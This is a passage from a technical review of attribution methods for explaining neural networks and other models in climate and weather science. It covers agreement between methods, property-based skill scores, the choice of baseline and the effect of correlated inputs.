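Agreement between the same two maps is therefore 33% or 87%, depending on the measure. The rank correlation is high even though the maps differ on whether B, one of the most important inputs, raises or lowers the prediction. The pattern correlation from the earlier benchmarks, by contrast, accounts for signs and is 0.51 here.

The overlap also depends on k and on the number of inputs, n. The top k inputs of two random rankings have k²/n inputs in common on average. In the example this is 1.5 of 3, so an overlap of 2 is hardly better than chance. If k equals n, the overlap is always 100%.

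These measures work better for a short list of distinct inputs than for a map. If two methods highlight the same river but one map is shifted by one grid point, their top ten points may not overlap at all. Comparing superpixels or whole weather features would avoid this.

### Counts for storms and icy roads

Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, applied two of the measures to four weather models. Three are logistic regressions, which add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability. They estimate whether a forecast storm will produce a tornado, severe hail or severe wind, each from 113 inputs that describe the storm and its surroundings. The fourth, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), uses 30 inputs to estimate whether a road surface is below freezing.

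The researchers compared nine ways of ranking the inputs of the storm models and ten for the road model. Most of these rank inputs by their importance to the model as a whole. SHAP and LIME explain single predictions, so the researchers summed their absolute attributions over 50,000 samples to get overall rankings. This step discards the signs, so the study does not report sign agreement.

On average, two methods shared 6 of their top 10 inputs but agreed on the ranks of only 2 or 3. Even the count of matching ranks was lenient, because Flora and colleagues treated ranks that differed by one as the same, reasoning that tiny differences in importance can separate neighbouring ranks.

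An overlap of 6 is well above chance. Two random top-10 lists would share about 0.9 inputs on average for the storm models and 3.3 for the road model. The road model's higher chance level may partly explain why the methods agreed more on its top inputs.

The methods ranked different inputs as most important for predicting tornadoes. The top input was the north–south wind near the ground for two methods, the length of the storm's longer axis for one, and rotation in the lowest two kilometres of the atmosphere for the others. Flora and colleagues considered all these rankings physically plausible, so a meteorologist who saw only one would have had little reason to doubt it.

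The numbers don't apply to the river-counting network because they come from simpler models with far fewer inputs, and from comparisons of overall rankings instead of maps of single predictions. No comparable count seems to exist for neural networks trained on atmospheric data. Bommer and colleagues, whose network predicts the decade of a climate map, scored each method's properties but not the agreement between methods.

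*Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (2025) comes closer by comparing attribution methods on a model that forecasts rain from radar images an hour ahead. Integrated Gradients did best in its deletion test, but the test doesn't measure how much the methods' maps differed. The result is still a useful contrast with the atmospheric river case, where the Integrated Gradients map was unreadable.

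### Whether agreement is evidence

Because no method was best in every respect, Mamalakis and colleagues recommend applying many methods and interpreting the maps together, with each method's weaknesses in mind. For rankings, Flora and colleagues similarly suggest taking the median rank of each input over all methods and using the spread of its ranks as a measure of uncertainty.

The advice assumes that the methods make different mistakes. Suppose a method gets the sign of a region's contribution right 80% of the time. If two such methods make errors independently and both give the same sign, the probability that the sign is right is

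0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If the two are really the same method under different names, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.8.

Input×Gradient and LRP-z form one such pair among the twelve river maps, and LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor form another. LRP-composite is closely related to the second pair because it uses the LRP-α1β0 rule in eight of this network's ten layers, and its flat-rule variant uses the rule in nearly as many. Five methods clearly highlighted both rivers, but all except Deep SHAP share this rule, so the evidence is closer to two methods agreeing than to five.

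Such agreement can be misleading. On the circles and squares, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor agreed perfectly and had the lowest scores of all.

In all three storm models, SAGE and forward single-pass permutation ranked the top ten inputs identically. SAGE applies Shapley values to a model's skill instead of to a single prediction. Forward single-pass permutation shuffles the values of every input, which makes them useless, then restores one input at a time to see how much skill returns. Flora and colleagues suspect that the two methods agree because both ignore how inputs work together.

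In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (2022), the same team tested which rankings were accurate. They trained new models on 5,000 random subsets of the inputs and checked whether subsets with a higher total importance produced more skilful models. With the full set of inputs, SAGE's scores had the weakest relationship with skill of all the methods, and the relationship for forward single-pass permutation was also comparatively weak. So the two methods that agreed perfectly were among the least accurate. The test has limits, because a retrained model can use its inputs differently from the original, and most of the other methods scored about the same. Even so, it shows that methods can agree closely because they share a weakness.

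A shared framework may also explain some of the agreement among the better methods. SHAP, LIME and tree interpreter (a method for decision trees) tended to agree with each other more than with the permutation methods. *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences* (2024), by the same researchers, describes SHAP as a framework that unifies the other two, and SAGE as one that unifies the different versions of permutation importance.

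This also affects the median rank. For the storm models, five of the nine methods are SAGE or versions of permutation importance, so one family makes up the majority. Adding another version could shift the median without any new evidence about the model.

Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because two conflicting rankings can both be right. One input to the hail model is the maximum radar reflectivity between 3 and 5 km above the ground, a measure of how strongly a storm's rain and hail return a radar signal. It tied for the best median rank, but some methods ranked it among the least important inputs. The model had learned to use it to offset other, closely related inputs, so removing it would harm the forecasts even though it is of little use on its own. Methods that remove inputs measure the harm from losing an input, while methods that restore them measure how useful it is alone.

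Some disagreement comes from poor methods. For each model, Flora and colleagues compared the spread of rankings among the three most accurate methods with the average spread among any three. The spread was 0.20 times the average for hail and 0.68 times for tornadoes, but nearly equal to the average for severe wind and icy roads. Removing closely related inputs from the models reduced disagreement more consistently, cutting the spread of ranks by a factor of 2 to 10. Part of this reduction occurs because a shorter list of inputs has fewer possible ranks.

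Another risk of using many methods is that researchers have more maps to choose from. Flora and colleagues cite a finding by Krishna and colleagues that about a third of 25 participants tended to favour explanations that better matched their intuition. With twelve maps of the same prediction, a climate scientist can often find one that looks right.

Comparing methods is more useful when theory predicts how they should differ. In a logistic regression with independent inputs, the coefficients and backward single-pass permutation (which shuffles one input at a time) should give identical rankings. Flora and colleagues found little agreement between the two rankings and took this as a sign that correlated inputs had a strong effect. Similarly, if Input×Gradient and LRP-z give different maps for a ReLU network, the software probably has an error.

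## Ranking methods by their properties on a climate-decade prediction

When attribution methods produce different maps for the same real prediction, researchers can still test the maps' properties. For instance, they can check whether a map stays stable when the input changes slightly, or whether the prediction changes when they remove the inputs the map highlights. Bommer and colleagues brought this approach to climate science as an alternative to benchmarks with known answers, scoring ten methods on five properties. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024.

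### Naming the decade of a temperature map

The task comes from Labe and Barnes (2021). A network receives a map of annual average air temperature near the ground and must predict its decade, which is possible because the simulated planet warms over time. The maps come from 40 runs of one climate model, which all have the same external influences, such as greenhouse gases, but start from slightly different states of the atmosphere. Each run covers 1920 to 2080, giving 6,440 maps. Each map has 144 by 95 grid points, or 13,680 inputs. Bommer and colleagues standardised the temperatures at each grid point, so zero means the average over the training data. They kept eight runs for testing.

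The network gives a probability to each of 20 decades between 1900 and 2100. The predicted year is the average of the decades' central years, weighted by these probabilities. If the network gives 0.7 to a decade centred on 1995 and 0.3 to one centred on 2005, the predicted year is 1998.

The researchers trained a fully connected network and a small network with one convolutional layer. Over 50 training runs, the networks assigned an average of 67% and 71% of the test maps to the correct decade, respectively, with typical errors of 5.1 and 4.5 years. Since the two networks are about equally accurate, accuracy is unlikely to explain differences in how well the attribution methods score on them.

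Eight of the ten methods also appear in the synthetic benchmarks. The other two are NoiseGrad, which averages slopes over copies of the network with randomly altered weights, and FusionGrad, which alters both the weights and the input. The study's sensitivity methods are Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. LRP-composite is used only for the convolutional network, because it reduces to LRP-z in the other network.

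### Five properties and how to measure them

Robustness is the stability of a map under small changes in the input. To calculate the Local Lipschitz Estimate, the researchers add random noise δ to the input ten times, draw a new map A each time, and take the largest ratio of the change in the map to the change in the input:

max ‖A(x) − A(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

The double bars denote the Euclidean length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A low value means a robust map.

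Faithfulness is how much the prediction depends on the inputs ranked highest in the map. The researchers measure it with ROAD ("remove and debias"), a refined deletion test. They remove the top 1% of grid points, then the top 2%, and so on up to 50%, filling each gap with an estimate based on neighbouring points, plus some noise. At each step they record the share of 50 maps for which the network still predicts the same decade. The score is the area under this curve, and it is low if the predictions change early.

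Randomization is the extent to which the map changes when the network does. The Model Parameter Randomization Test follows the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues on photographs. The researchers disturb the weights of one layer after another, starting at the output, and correlate each new map with the original. The score is the average over the L layers:

(1/L) Σ ρ(A, Aₗ)

where Aₗ is the map after disturbing layer l and ρ is the correlation. Low values are good here too.

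Complexity concerns how many inputs share the attribution, on the assumption that a map with a few strong features is easier to interpret. Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. With the absolute attributions sorted from the smallest, a₁, to the largest, a_d, it is

Σ (2i − d − 1) aᵢ / (d Σ aᵢ)

Four equal attributions give 0, while 0, 0, 0 and 8 give 0.75. High values mean low complexity, which counts as good.

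Localization is the overlap between the attribution map and a region the researchers chose in advance. The Top-K metric is the share of the highest-ranked 10% of grid points that lie inside the region. Bommer and colleagues chose a box in the North Atlantic, where part of the ocean cools in the simulations despite global warming.

These metrics have different scales, so the researchers converted each into a skill score by comparing it with the score of a random map, q_rand:

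S = 1 − q / q_rand, if a perfect score is 0

S = (q − q_rand) / (1 − q_rand), if a perfect score is 1

A skill of 0 is no better than random, and a skill of 1 is perfect. For example, a random map with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a Gini index of about 0.33, so a method with a Gini index of 0.60 would have a skill of (0.60 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.40.

### The scores for both networks

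The table gives the skill scores on these five metrics, averaged over random samples of correctly predicted maps.

| Property | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 for all methods | Lower overall and more varied; LRP-composite best |
| Faithfulness | Up to 0.6 for Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z; up to 0.42 for LRP-α1β0; lower for sensitivity methods | Same leading methods; LRP-composite, LRP-α1β0 and Deep SHAP weaker |
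| Randomization | 0.58 to 0.99; sensitivity methods best, LRP-α1β0 worst | Sensitivity methods best |
| Complexity | Up to 0.47; attribution methods better | Attribution methods slightly better, except LRP-α1β0 |
| Localization | Up to 0.33; LRP-α1β0 best | Up to 0.33; FusionGrad best, LRP-composite worst |

Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z did well on robustness, faithfulness and complexity, and less well on randomization. The sensitivity methods were about as robust and responded more to changes in the network's weights, but their maps were less faithful and more complex.

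The methods differ little in robustness on the fully connected network. The random reference map probably explains part of this. The researchers drew a new one for every noisy input, and almost any method is more stable than a map that changes completely each time. Averaging over noisy inputs, as SmoothGrad does, brought no significant improvement on this network, though it helped on the convolutional one.

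Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity methods score low on faithfulness partly because of how faithfulness is defined. The test removes an input to measure its contribution to the prediction, while sensitivity methods estimate the slope of the prediction with respect to that input.

The results also depend on the choice of metric. The researchers used a second metric for each property on the fully connected network. For faithfulness, ROAD gave every method positive skill, but the second metric gave some sensitivity methods negative skill. For complexity, the second metric was the entropy of the map, and all the methods scored much like random maps. Entropy alone would therefore suggest that no method gives a concise map. The researchers recommend Sparseness instead because climate data vary so much from year to year.

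The low localization scores need a correction for the size of the box. It covers roughly 600 grid points, while the top 10% of the map is 1,368 points. Even if every point in the box ranked in the top 10%, the box would contain only about 44% of the top points, which limits the skill to about 0.41. A score of 0.33 is therefore fairly close to the maximum. Bommer and colleagues suggest instead that the box had the wrong size or location. The second localization metric, which has no such limit, also gave low scores.

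### Two readings of the year 2068

Bommer and colleagues explained the fully connected network's prediction for 2068 with both Deep SHAP and LRP-z to show why the choice of method matters. The two maps agree over Australia and much of the Antarctic but have opposite signs in some other areas. In the North Atlantic, they show different evidence for the predicted decade.

The sign of an attribution affects how we interpret the network's prediction. If the cool patch in the North Atlantic has a positive attribution, it helped the network identify the decade, and the network has learned a regional pattern of climate change. If the attribution is negative, the patch counted against the predicted decade, and the network must have relied on warming elsewhere.

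The researchers used the property scores to choose LRP-z, and concluded that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic and its cool patch. But Deep SHAP was also among the four most faithful methods on this network. It was only slightly worse on robustness and randomization, and neither property tests whether a sign is correct. So the scores give little reason to prefer the LRP-z explanation to the Deep SHAP one.

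The finding also matches Labe and Barnes, who identified the North Atlantic as a key region. This is weaker support than it appears, because they also used LRP. The localization score has the same problem, since it is higher for maps that highlight a region chosen partly based on earlier LRP maps.

### Where the synthetic benchmarks agree

The faithfulness ranking on the fully connected network resembles the ranking on the synthetic temperature data. Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z do best in both, followed by LRP-α1β0, and the sensitivity methods do worst. LRP-α1β0 also did poorly on the circles and squares. The agreement about LRP-α1β0 is useful evidence because it comes from different networks and different kinds of test. The agreement about sensitivity methods is weaker evidence because both tests score slopes as if they were contributions.

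LRP-composite is the main exception. It had the highest pattern correlation on the circles and squares, but on the decade task it was less faithful than most other attribution methods. Bommer and colleagues conclude that the method trades faithfulness for maps that are more robust and easier to read.

However, the two studies used different composites, so both results can be right. Mamalakis and colleagues combined LRP-z with LRP-α1β0. Bommer and colleagues list LRP-ε, LRP-γ (which strengthens positive contributions without discarding negative ones), and a special rule for the input layer. The circles-and-squares benchmark also favoured smooth maps, which would have helped the composite there.

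Deep SHAP scored about as well as Integrated Gradients on the circles and squares, but was clearly weaker on the convolutional decade network. The researchers suspect that correlated inputs caused the weaker result.

Bommer and colleagues compared their rankings only with published benchmark results, so their study doesn't show how well the properties predict accuracy. A more direct comparison would be to calculate all five scores on a synthetic dataset and check whether the methods with the best scores also come closest to the true attribution.

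### Whether good scores mean good maps

The researchers argue for property scores because these need no true attribution, so scientists can calculate them for the network they want to explain. A synthetic benchmark ranks methods on a network trained for the benchmark, and the ranking may not hold for another network. The decade study supports this concern. Faithfulness and randomization followed a similar pattern on both networks, but the rankings for robustness, complexity and localization changed with the architecture.

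Bommer and colleagues propose that scientists first decide which properties their task requires, then calculate the skill scores and choose a method or a combination of methods. For example, randomization is essential if the network's parameters have a physical meaning, while localization is of little use if nobody can name a region in advance. For the decade task, they suggest using a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad alongside LRP-z because their strengths are complementary.

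A method can do well on some of the properties without explaining anything. For example, a method that returned the same map for every input, with a single nonzero grid point, would have perfect robustness and a Sparseness of almost 1. It would fail on randomization and probably on faithfulness, so the final ranking depends on how much weight the user gives each property.

Higgs and colleagues object that robustness may be the wrong goal for many Earth systems. Near a tipping point or critical threshold, a small change in the input can have a large effect, and an accurate map should change too. For example, the function f = ReLU(x) responds only when x is above zero. Its slope is 1 at x = 0.01 and 0 at x = −0.01. The Gradient map is correct at both points, but it looks extremely fragile because it changes by 50 times as much as the input. A method that blurred the threshold would get a better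 robustness score but describe the function less accurately.

They also object that faithfulness tests, like other deletion tests, usually produce states that cannot occur in nature. ROAD reduces the problem by filling gaps from neighbouring points, but the whole map may still be physically inconsistent.

Redundant information is another difficulty, because the simulated world warms almost everywhere and a network may still identify the decade after losing the region it relied on most. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) tested the metrics themselves on satellite images and found that faithfulness metrics work poorly when a class covers much of the image and many areas carry the same evidence. Localization and complexity metrics also worked poorly on such images, while randomization metrics did comparatively well. Complexity is a questionable criterion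 for the decade task in particular, because if the network identifies a decade by warming across the globe, the correct map is spread out and should have a low Sparseness.

### Property scores in studies from 2025 and 2026

Weather and climate researchers have begun to use such scores, though sometimes only one of them. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* compared methods with a deletion test, but still relied on weather experts' judgement when examining example maps afterwards. In one example, the attributions were high at the edge of the radar's range, probably because the storm was moving in from outside it. The paper treats this as an artefact.

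In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) used Sparseness, ROAD and the Local Lipschitz Estimate on a network that forecasts the weather over France one hour at a time. They mapped how its rain forecasts for Paris depended on the west-to-east wind high in the atmosphere. When they added moderate noise to the wind, the network's forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of the sensitivity map moved 10 to 15 km on average. For forecasts five hours ahead, the centre moved about 115 km.

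The team treats this movement as a failure of the explanation method because the forecasts hardly changed. But a network's slopes can change a lot while its output barely does, so the movement may be a real feature of the network that a more stable map would hide.

The study's own method, WassersteinGrad, combines 20 noisy maps by compromising between the positions of their features instead of averaging the maps point by point. On one robustness metric, it scored about 21 times better than SmoothGrad. Its gain in faithfulness was tiny, with a score of 0.762 against SmoothGrad's 0.757 at five hours ahead (higher is better in this study) and standard errors of about 0.02. The most robust version of the method also discards all signs, but none of the three properties penalises this enough to stop it from ranking first on faithfulness and robustness.

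Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026) changed the metrics in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*. Adding independent noise creates unphysical inputs, so they measured robustness by comparing each attribution map with the maps for the most similar 1% of states in the training data. They replaced Sparseness with a coherence score, which is high when neighbouring grid points have similar values, because the equations governing the ocean and atmosphere usually produce smooth patterns.

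Their networks forecast the temperature of the eastern tropical Pacific from the output of a simplified climate model. When three kinds of network forecast one extreme El Niño ten months ahead, Integrated Gradients had a robustness of 0.44 to 0.56, while the team's new method, which combines slopes from the whole training set, scored 0.86 to 0.89. Part of the new method's robustness is built in, because it applies the same combined slopes to every input. For forecasts only one month ahead, all the methods scored at least 0.94. Similar ocean states have more time to diverge over a longer forecast, so some of the lower robustness at ten months may reflect the physics rather than a fault in the older methods.

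Hui and colleagues also defined an attribution score, using the term in an unusual sense. They treat a map as a direction in which to change the input and measure how much of the prediction that change reproduces. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients correctly gives each input a contribution of 1. But moving both inputs by the same amount leaves f unchanged, so this correct map scores 0. Integrated Gradients scored only 0.035 on their convolutional network, but this is therefore no evidence that its contributions were wrong.

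Both new methods did best on most of the criteria their inventors used. This is unsurprising, because Essafouri and colleagues tuned a setting to balance faithfulness, sparseness and robustness, and Hui and colleagues designed their method around their four scores. The El Niño team also ran a test that did not depend on those scores. They nudged the climate model itself along the pattern in their map, which generally produced a strong El Niño or La Niña ten months later. This shows that the pattern matters in the model's physics, but the experiment tested the effect of changing the ocean, not how much each grid point contributed to the original forecast.

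## How the choice of baseline changes the correct answer

Mamalakis and colleagues derived the true attributions in their temperature benchmark for a baseline of zero. Any other baseline would have given different true attributions for the same maps and the same known function. For an additively separable function with terms Cᵢ, the true attribution of input i for a baseline x′ is

Tᵢ = Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(x′ᵢ)

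In the two-input example, F = 2 at x = (2, 1), where the two terms are 4 and −2. Three baselines give three true attributions:

| Baseline | F at the baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 1) | 5 | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The attributions in all three rows are correct. With the second baseline, x₂ has zero attribution because its value is the same in the baseline and the input. With the third, the attribution of x₁ changes sign because the prediction is lower than it would be with the baseline's larger x₁.

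A mismatched baseline can badly distort a benchmark score. Suppose a researcher scores an attribution map that is perfect for the zero baseline against the true attribution when the baseline is another randomly chosen month. If the contributions in the two months are unrelated and equally variable, the pattern correlation is about 1/√2, or 0.71. The best methods in the temperature benchmark scored about 0.8, so the wrong baseline would lower the score more than the differences between the network and the formula do.

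### One prediction explained four times

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, showed the same effect on climate data. They used 80 runs of the CESM2 climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100, with greenhouse gas emissions rising in future years. As in the decade task, the runs differ in their internal variability, such as the timing of El Niño.

The network takes one run's map of annual average near-surface air temperature, with 10,512 grid points, and predicts the global average temperature for that year, averaged over all 80 runs. Averaging over the runs removes most of the internal variability, so the network must separate the warming caused by outside influences from everything else in the map. It has two hidden layers, with 8 and 5 neurons. After training on 70 runs, it had an average error of 0.068 °C on the other ten and an R² of about 99%.

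The researchers used Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP to explain a single prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in the 80th run. All the baselines except the map of zeros come from the same run.

| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | Sum of attributions | Question | Regions highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Why 15.4 °C and not 0 °C? | 55°S to 55°N, part of Antarctica |
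| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | What made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | What made 2022 cooler than 2025? | Northern Pacific and Southern Ocean, with small values |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | What made 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Most of the globe, especially the Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean and northern Pacific |

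Mamalakis and colleagues take the first map as a sign that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the globe above 0 °C. This reading is generous, because part of the pattern comes from the temperature scale. A tropical point at 27 °C is much further from zero than a cold point at 2 °C. In kelvin, the points would be at about 300 and 275, and they would receive similar credit with a baseline of zero if the network's slopes were similar.

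The Himalayas are important when the baseline is 1850–1880 but not when it is zero, probably because their annual average temperature is close to 0 °C. In an invented example, a Himalayan point warms from −1.0 to 0.5 °C, a tropical point warms from 26.2 to 27.0 °C, and the network has the same slope at both. The tropical point contributes 54 times as much as the Himalayan one when the baseline is zero, but only just over half as much when it is 1850–1880.

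With 1850–1880 as the baseline, the polar regions received little attribution even though they warmed strongly, so the network's average slopes there must be small. The researchers suspect that the network gives these regions little weight because their temperatures vary widely from year to year, but they did not test this.

The 2025 baseline contains a strong El Niño. Neither method highlighted it, and the researchers conclude that the network has learned to ignore El Niño when estimating long-term warming. There is some doubt about this conclusion. The predictions rise by about 0.04 °C a year between 2022 and the 2070–2100 average, which would give only about 0.1 °C in three years. Part of the 0.3 °C difference may therefore be an error in the prediction for 2025. El Niño also affects temperatures in the northern Pacific, one of the two highlighted regions, so it may still have influenced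 the prediction through that region.

### How closely the two methods agreed

Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps for all four baselines, though the researchers don't report a correlation coefficient between the two sets of maps. They think the methods agreed because the task is nearly linear. On an exactly linear network, the two methods always give the same result if they use the same baseline. Their close agreement here is therefore weak evidence that they would also agree on strongly nonlinear networks. A repeat with 12 hidden layers gave very similar results, but a deep network can also be nearly linear if its task is nearly linear.

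The baseline also affects attributions for networks that are not nearly linear. Higgs and colleagues changed the baseline for a network that forecasts Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three variables whose possible states form two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, Integrated Gradients treated the lobes roughly alike. With an extreme state on the left lobe as the baseline, the attributions were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. Higgs and colleagues warn that an "important" variable may simply be the one whose value differs most from the baseline.

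### Baselines built into the methods

Users of several common methods never choose a baseline, so they may not realise that there is one.

| Method | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | None |
| Input×Gradient, LRP-z, Occlusion-1 | Zero for every input |
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor | A separate reference for each neuron |
| PatternAttribution | No single state; depends on the training data |
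| Integrated Gradients | Chosen by the user, often zero by default |
| SHAP, Deep SHAP | One state or a sample of states, chosen by the user |

Users can change the baseline of Input×Gradient by multiplying the slopes by xᵢ − x′ᵢ instead of xᵢ. For LRP-z, they can make x′ the new zero by subtracting it from every input and adjusting the first-layer biases so that the predictions stay the same, as in the input-shift experiment on circles and squares.

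This does not work for LRP-α1β0, because its reference is not a single input state. At (2, 1) in the two-input example, the output neuron receives 2 from h₁, 2 from h₂ and −2 from h₃. To bring the output to zero, the rule's reference halves the two positive contributions and leaves the negative one unchanged. But h₁ contributes 1 when x₁ = 1 and h₂ contributes 1 when x₁ = 1.5, so no single input state satisfies both conditions.

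### What zero means after standardisation

Before training, researchers often standardise each input by subtracting its mean μᵢ and dividing by its standard deviation σᵢ. Dividing the input by σᵢ multiplies the slope by σᵢ, so Input×Gradient gives

[(xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ] · [σᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ] = (xᵢ − μᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

When researchers standardise the data, the standard deviation cancels out of the attribution, but the mean remains as a hidden baseline. If they calculate the mean separately for each grid point, that baseline is the climatology of the training period. Using departures from normal, as in the synthetic temperature benchmark, has the same effect.

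Climatology is often a sensible baseline, but it depends on the training period. In the decade task, for example, zero is the average of a climate that warms from 1920 to 2080. Standardising the CESM2 maps in the same way would have given a fifth baseline, the average of 1850 to 2100. That average is probably not far from the climate of 2022, so the attributions would have added up to a small number even though 2022 was much warmer than 1850–1880.

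The network that counted atmospheric rivers had yet another baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues standardised each of its three quantities with one mean for all samples and grid points, so zero represents an atmosphere with the same wind and amount of water vapour everywhere. Against this baseline, ordinary tropical air counts as unusually moist, and a method with a built-in baseline of zero may attribute some of the network's output to that moisture.

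### When zero credit is correct

Input×Gradient and most LRP rules assign zero to any input whose value is zero. For an additive function with a zero baseline, this is correct, because Cᵢ(0) − Cᵢ(0) = 0. Mamalakis and colleagues list it as a fault, but it is one only when the user intends a different baseline.

This can easily happen with seasonal forecasts. Suppose the second input of the two-input example, which lowers rainfall when it is warm, was at 2 last winter and has returned to its normal value of 0. A forecaster wants to know why this winter will be wetter than the last one. The return to normal contributes 0 − (−4) = 4 units of rain to the difference. A method with a hidden baseline of zero attributes none of this to the input, while Integrated Gradients with last winter as the baseline attributes all 4 units to it.

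The shifted images of circles and squares had the same mismatch. The true attribution used a blank image as its baseline, but the methods with a built-in baseline of zero compared each image with one in which every pixel had the value of a frame.

### Which disagreements remain

At (2, 1), Input×Gradient gives (6, −2), while Integrated Gradients with the baseline (1, 1) gives (3, 0). With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (4, −2), which matches Input×Gradient for x₂ but is 2 lower for x₁ because the slope for x₁ changes between 0 and 2. If both methods use the baseline (1, 1), they both give (3, 0), since the slopes are constant between that baseline and the input.

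Using the same baseline for each method removes disagreements caused by comparing a prediction with different states. Mamalakis and colleagues warn that researchers could otherwise mistake these disagreements for real differences between methods, especially as geoscience papers usually don't discuss the baseline. The 2068 temperature map, where Deep SHAP and LRP-z gave opposite signs to some areas, is worth rechecking because LRP-z used the training average as its baseline and Deep SHAP may have used a different one.

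Changing the baseline would probably not remove the noise in the gradient-based maps of atmospheric rivers, because it mainly changes the distances between the inputs and the baseline, which are multiplied by the slopes. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also give different attributions with the same baseline when inputs interact.

The sign errors of LRP-α1β0 also remain, although one can find a baseline that makes them look correct. In the two-input example, its map (2, 0) is the true attribution for the baseline (1.33, 1). Splitting h₃ in two, a harmless change in wiring, changes the map to (1.6, 0.4), which is the true attribution for a baseline of about (1.47, 1.2). No user chose either baseline, and they differ only because of the wiring. Researchers should choose the baseline before they see the results, because one chosen afterwards can justify very different maps.

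Slopes and contributions are different quantities, but they become more alike when the baseline is close to the input. If an input is a small distance d from its baseline value, its contribution is approximately its slope times d. When Higgs and colleagues drew SHAP's baseline states from real Lorenz-63 states near the one they were explaining, SHAP's pattern of importance resembled the Gradient method's.

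### Baselines that cannot occur

The training data never included a planet at 0 °C everywhere, so training did not determine the network's output for such a map. The CESM2 network returned almost 0 °C, but an equally accurate network might have returned 5 °C. The second network's attributions would then have added up to 10.4 °C instead of 15.4 °C, even if both networks gave the same output for every realistic map.

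Averages can be unrealistic as well. If a weather front lies in a different place every day, the average map contains no front. Higgs and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients can pass through unphysical states even if the baseline and the input are both realistic. For example, the midpoint between a map with a storm over Ireland and one with a storm over Norway is a map with two storms of half the strength.

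Higgs and colleagues recommend realistic baselines, such as another member of an ensemble or an observed state with similar large-scale conditions. But a real state's own weather also affects the comparison, as El Niño did in the 2025 map. A 30-year average reduces this problem but may be less realistic.

For classification, Mamalakis and colleagues think a single baseline is enough, because the classes already provide the alternatives to compare. Following Sundararajan and colleagues, they recommend a baseline that contains no information, so that the network favours no class. Such a baseline may be hard to find in climate data. In the decade task, for instance, the average map for 1920 to 2080 probably looks like a map from a particular decade near the middle of the warming.

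### Averaging over many baselines

Another option is to calculate the attributions for many baselines and average them. When the method is Integrated Gradients, this is known as Expected Gradients. For an additive function, the result is

Tᵢ = Cᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of Cᵢ(x′ᵢ) over the baselines)

Averaging attributions over several baselines can give a different answer from using the average state as the baseline. In the two-input example, take the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0). The first term is 0 at (0, 0) and 4 at (2, 0), so its average is 2 and the averaged attribution to x₁ is 4 − 2 = 2. The average of the two states is (1, 0), where the first term is 1, so the attribution to x₁ with that baseline is 3. The averaged attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baselines. In climate, the difference matters wherever warm and cold departures have effects of different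 sizes. Averaging also hides that x₁ contributes 4 relative to (0, 0) and nothing relative to (2, 0).

Averaging over baselines avoids automatically giving any fixed value zero credit. In the photographs used in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), Integrated Gradients with a black baseline could not highlight black pixels. Expected Gradients avoided this restriction by using a dataset of images as baselines. In particle physics, according to *FRInGe* (2026), Bardhan and colleagues found that averaging over background events can give more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero.

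The user still has to choose which states to average over. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes a normal distribution centred on the input as a common choice. For a linear function, every attribution then averages to zero because the baselines are distributed symmetrically around the input.

*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) criticises Expected Gradients for giving all baselines equal weight, however relevant they are to the input. The same problem would arise if a scientist used baselines from every month to explain a January forecast made from raw temperatures. Much of the attribution map would show only that January differs from July. Using only past Januaries as baselines would remove the seasonal cycle, and using only Januaries without an El Niño would give another correct attribution.

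## What correlated inputs do to attributions

When inputs are correlated, two equally accurate networks can have different correct attribution maps for the same prediction and baseline. Suppose the temperatures of two neighbouring patches of ocean, x₁ and x₂, are nearly always equal, and the known function is y = 2x₁. A network could predict y well by learning any of the functions in this table. The attributions are for x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero.

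| Function the network learns | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3x₁ − x₂ | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Each row correctly explains its own network, and only the sum over the pair is stable. If both temperatures have a variance of 1 and their correlation is ρ, the functions x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ each explain this share of the variance in y:

R² = 1 − (1 − ρ)/2

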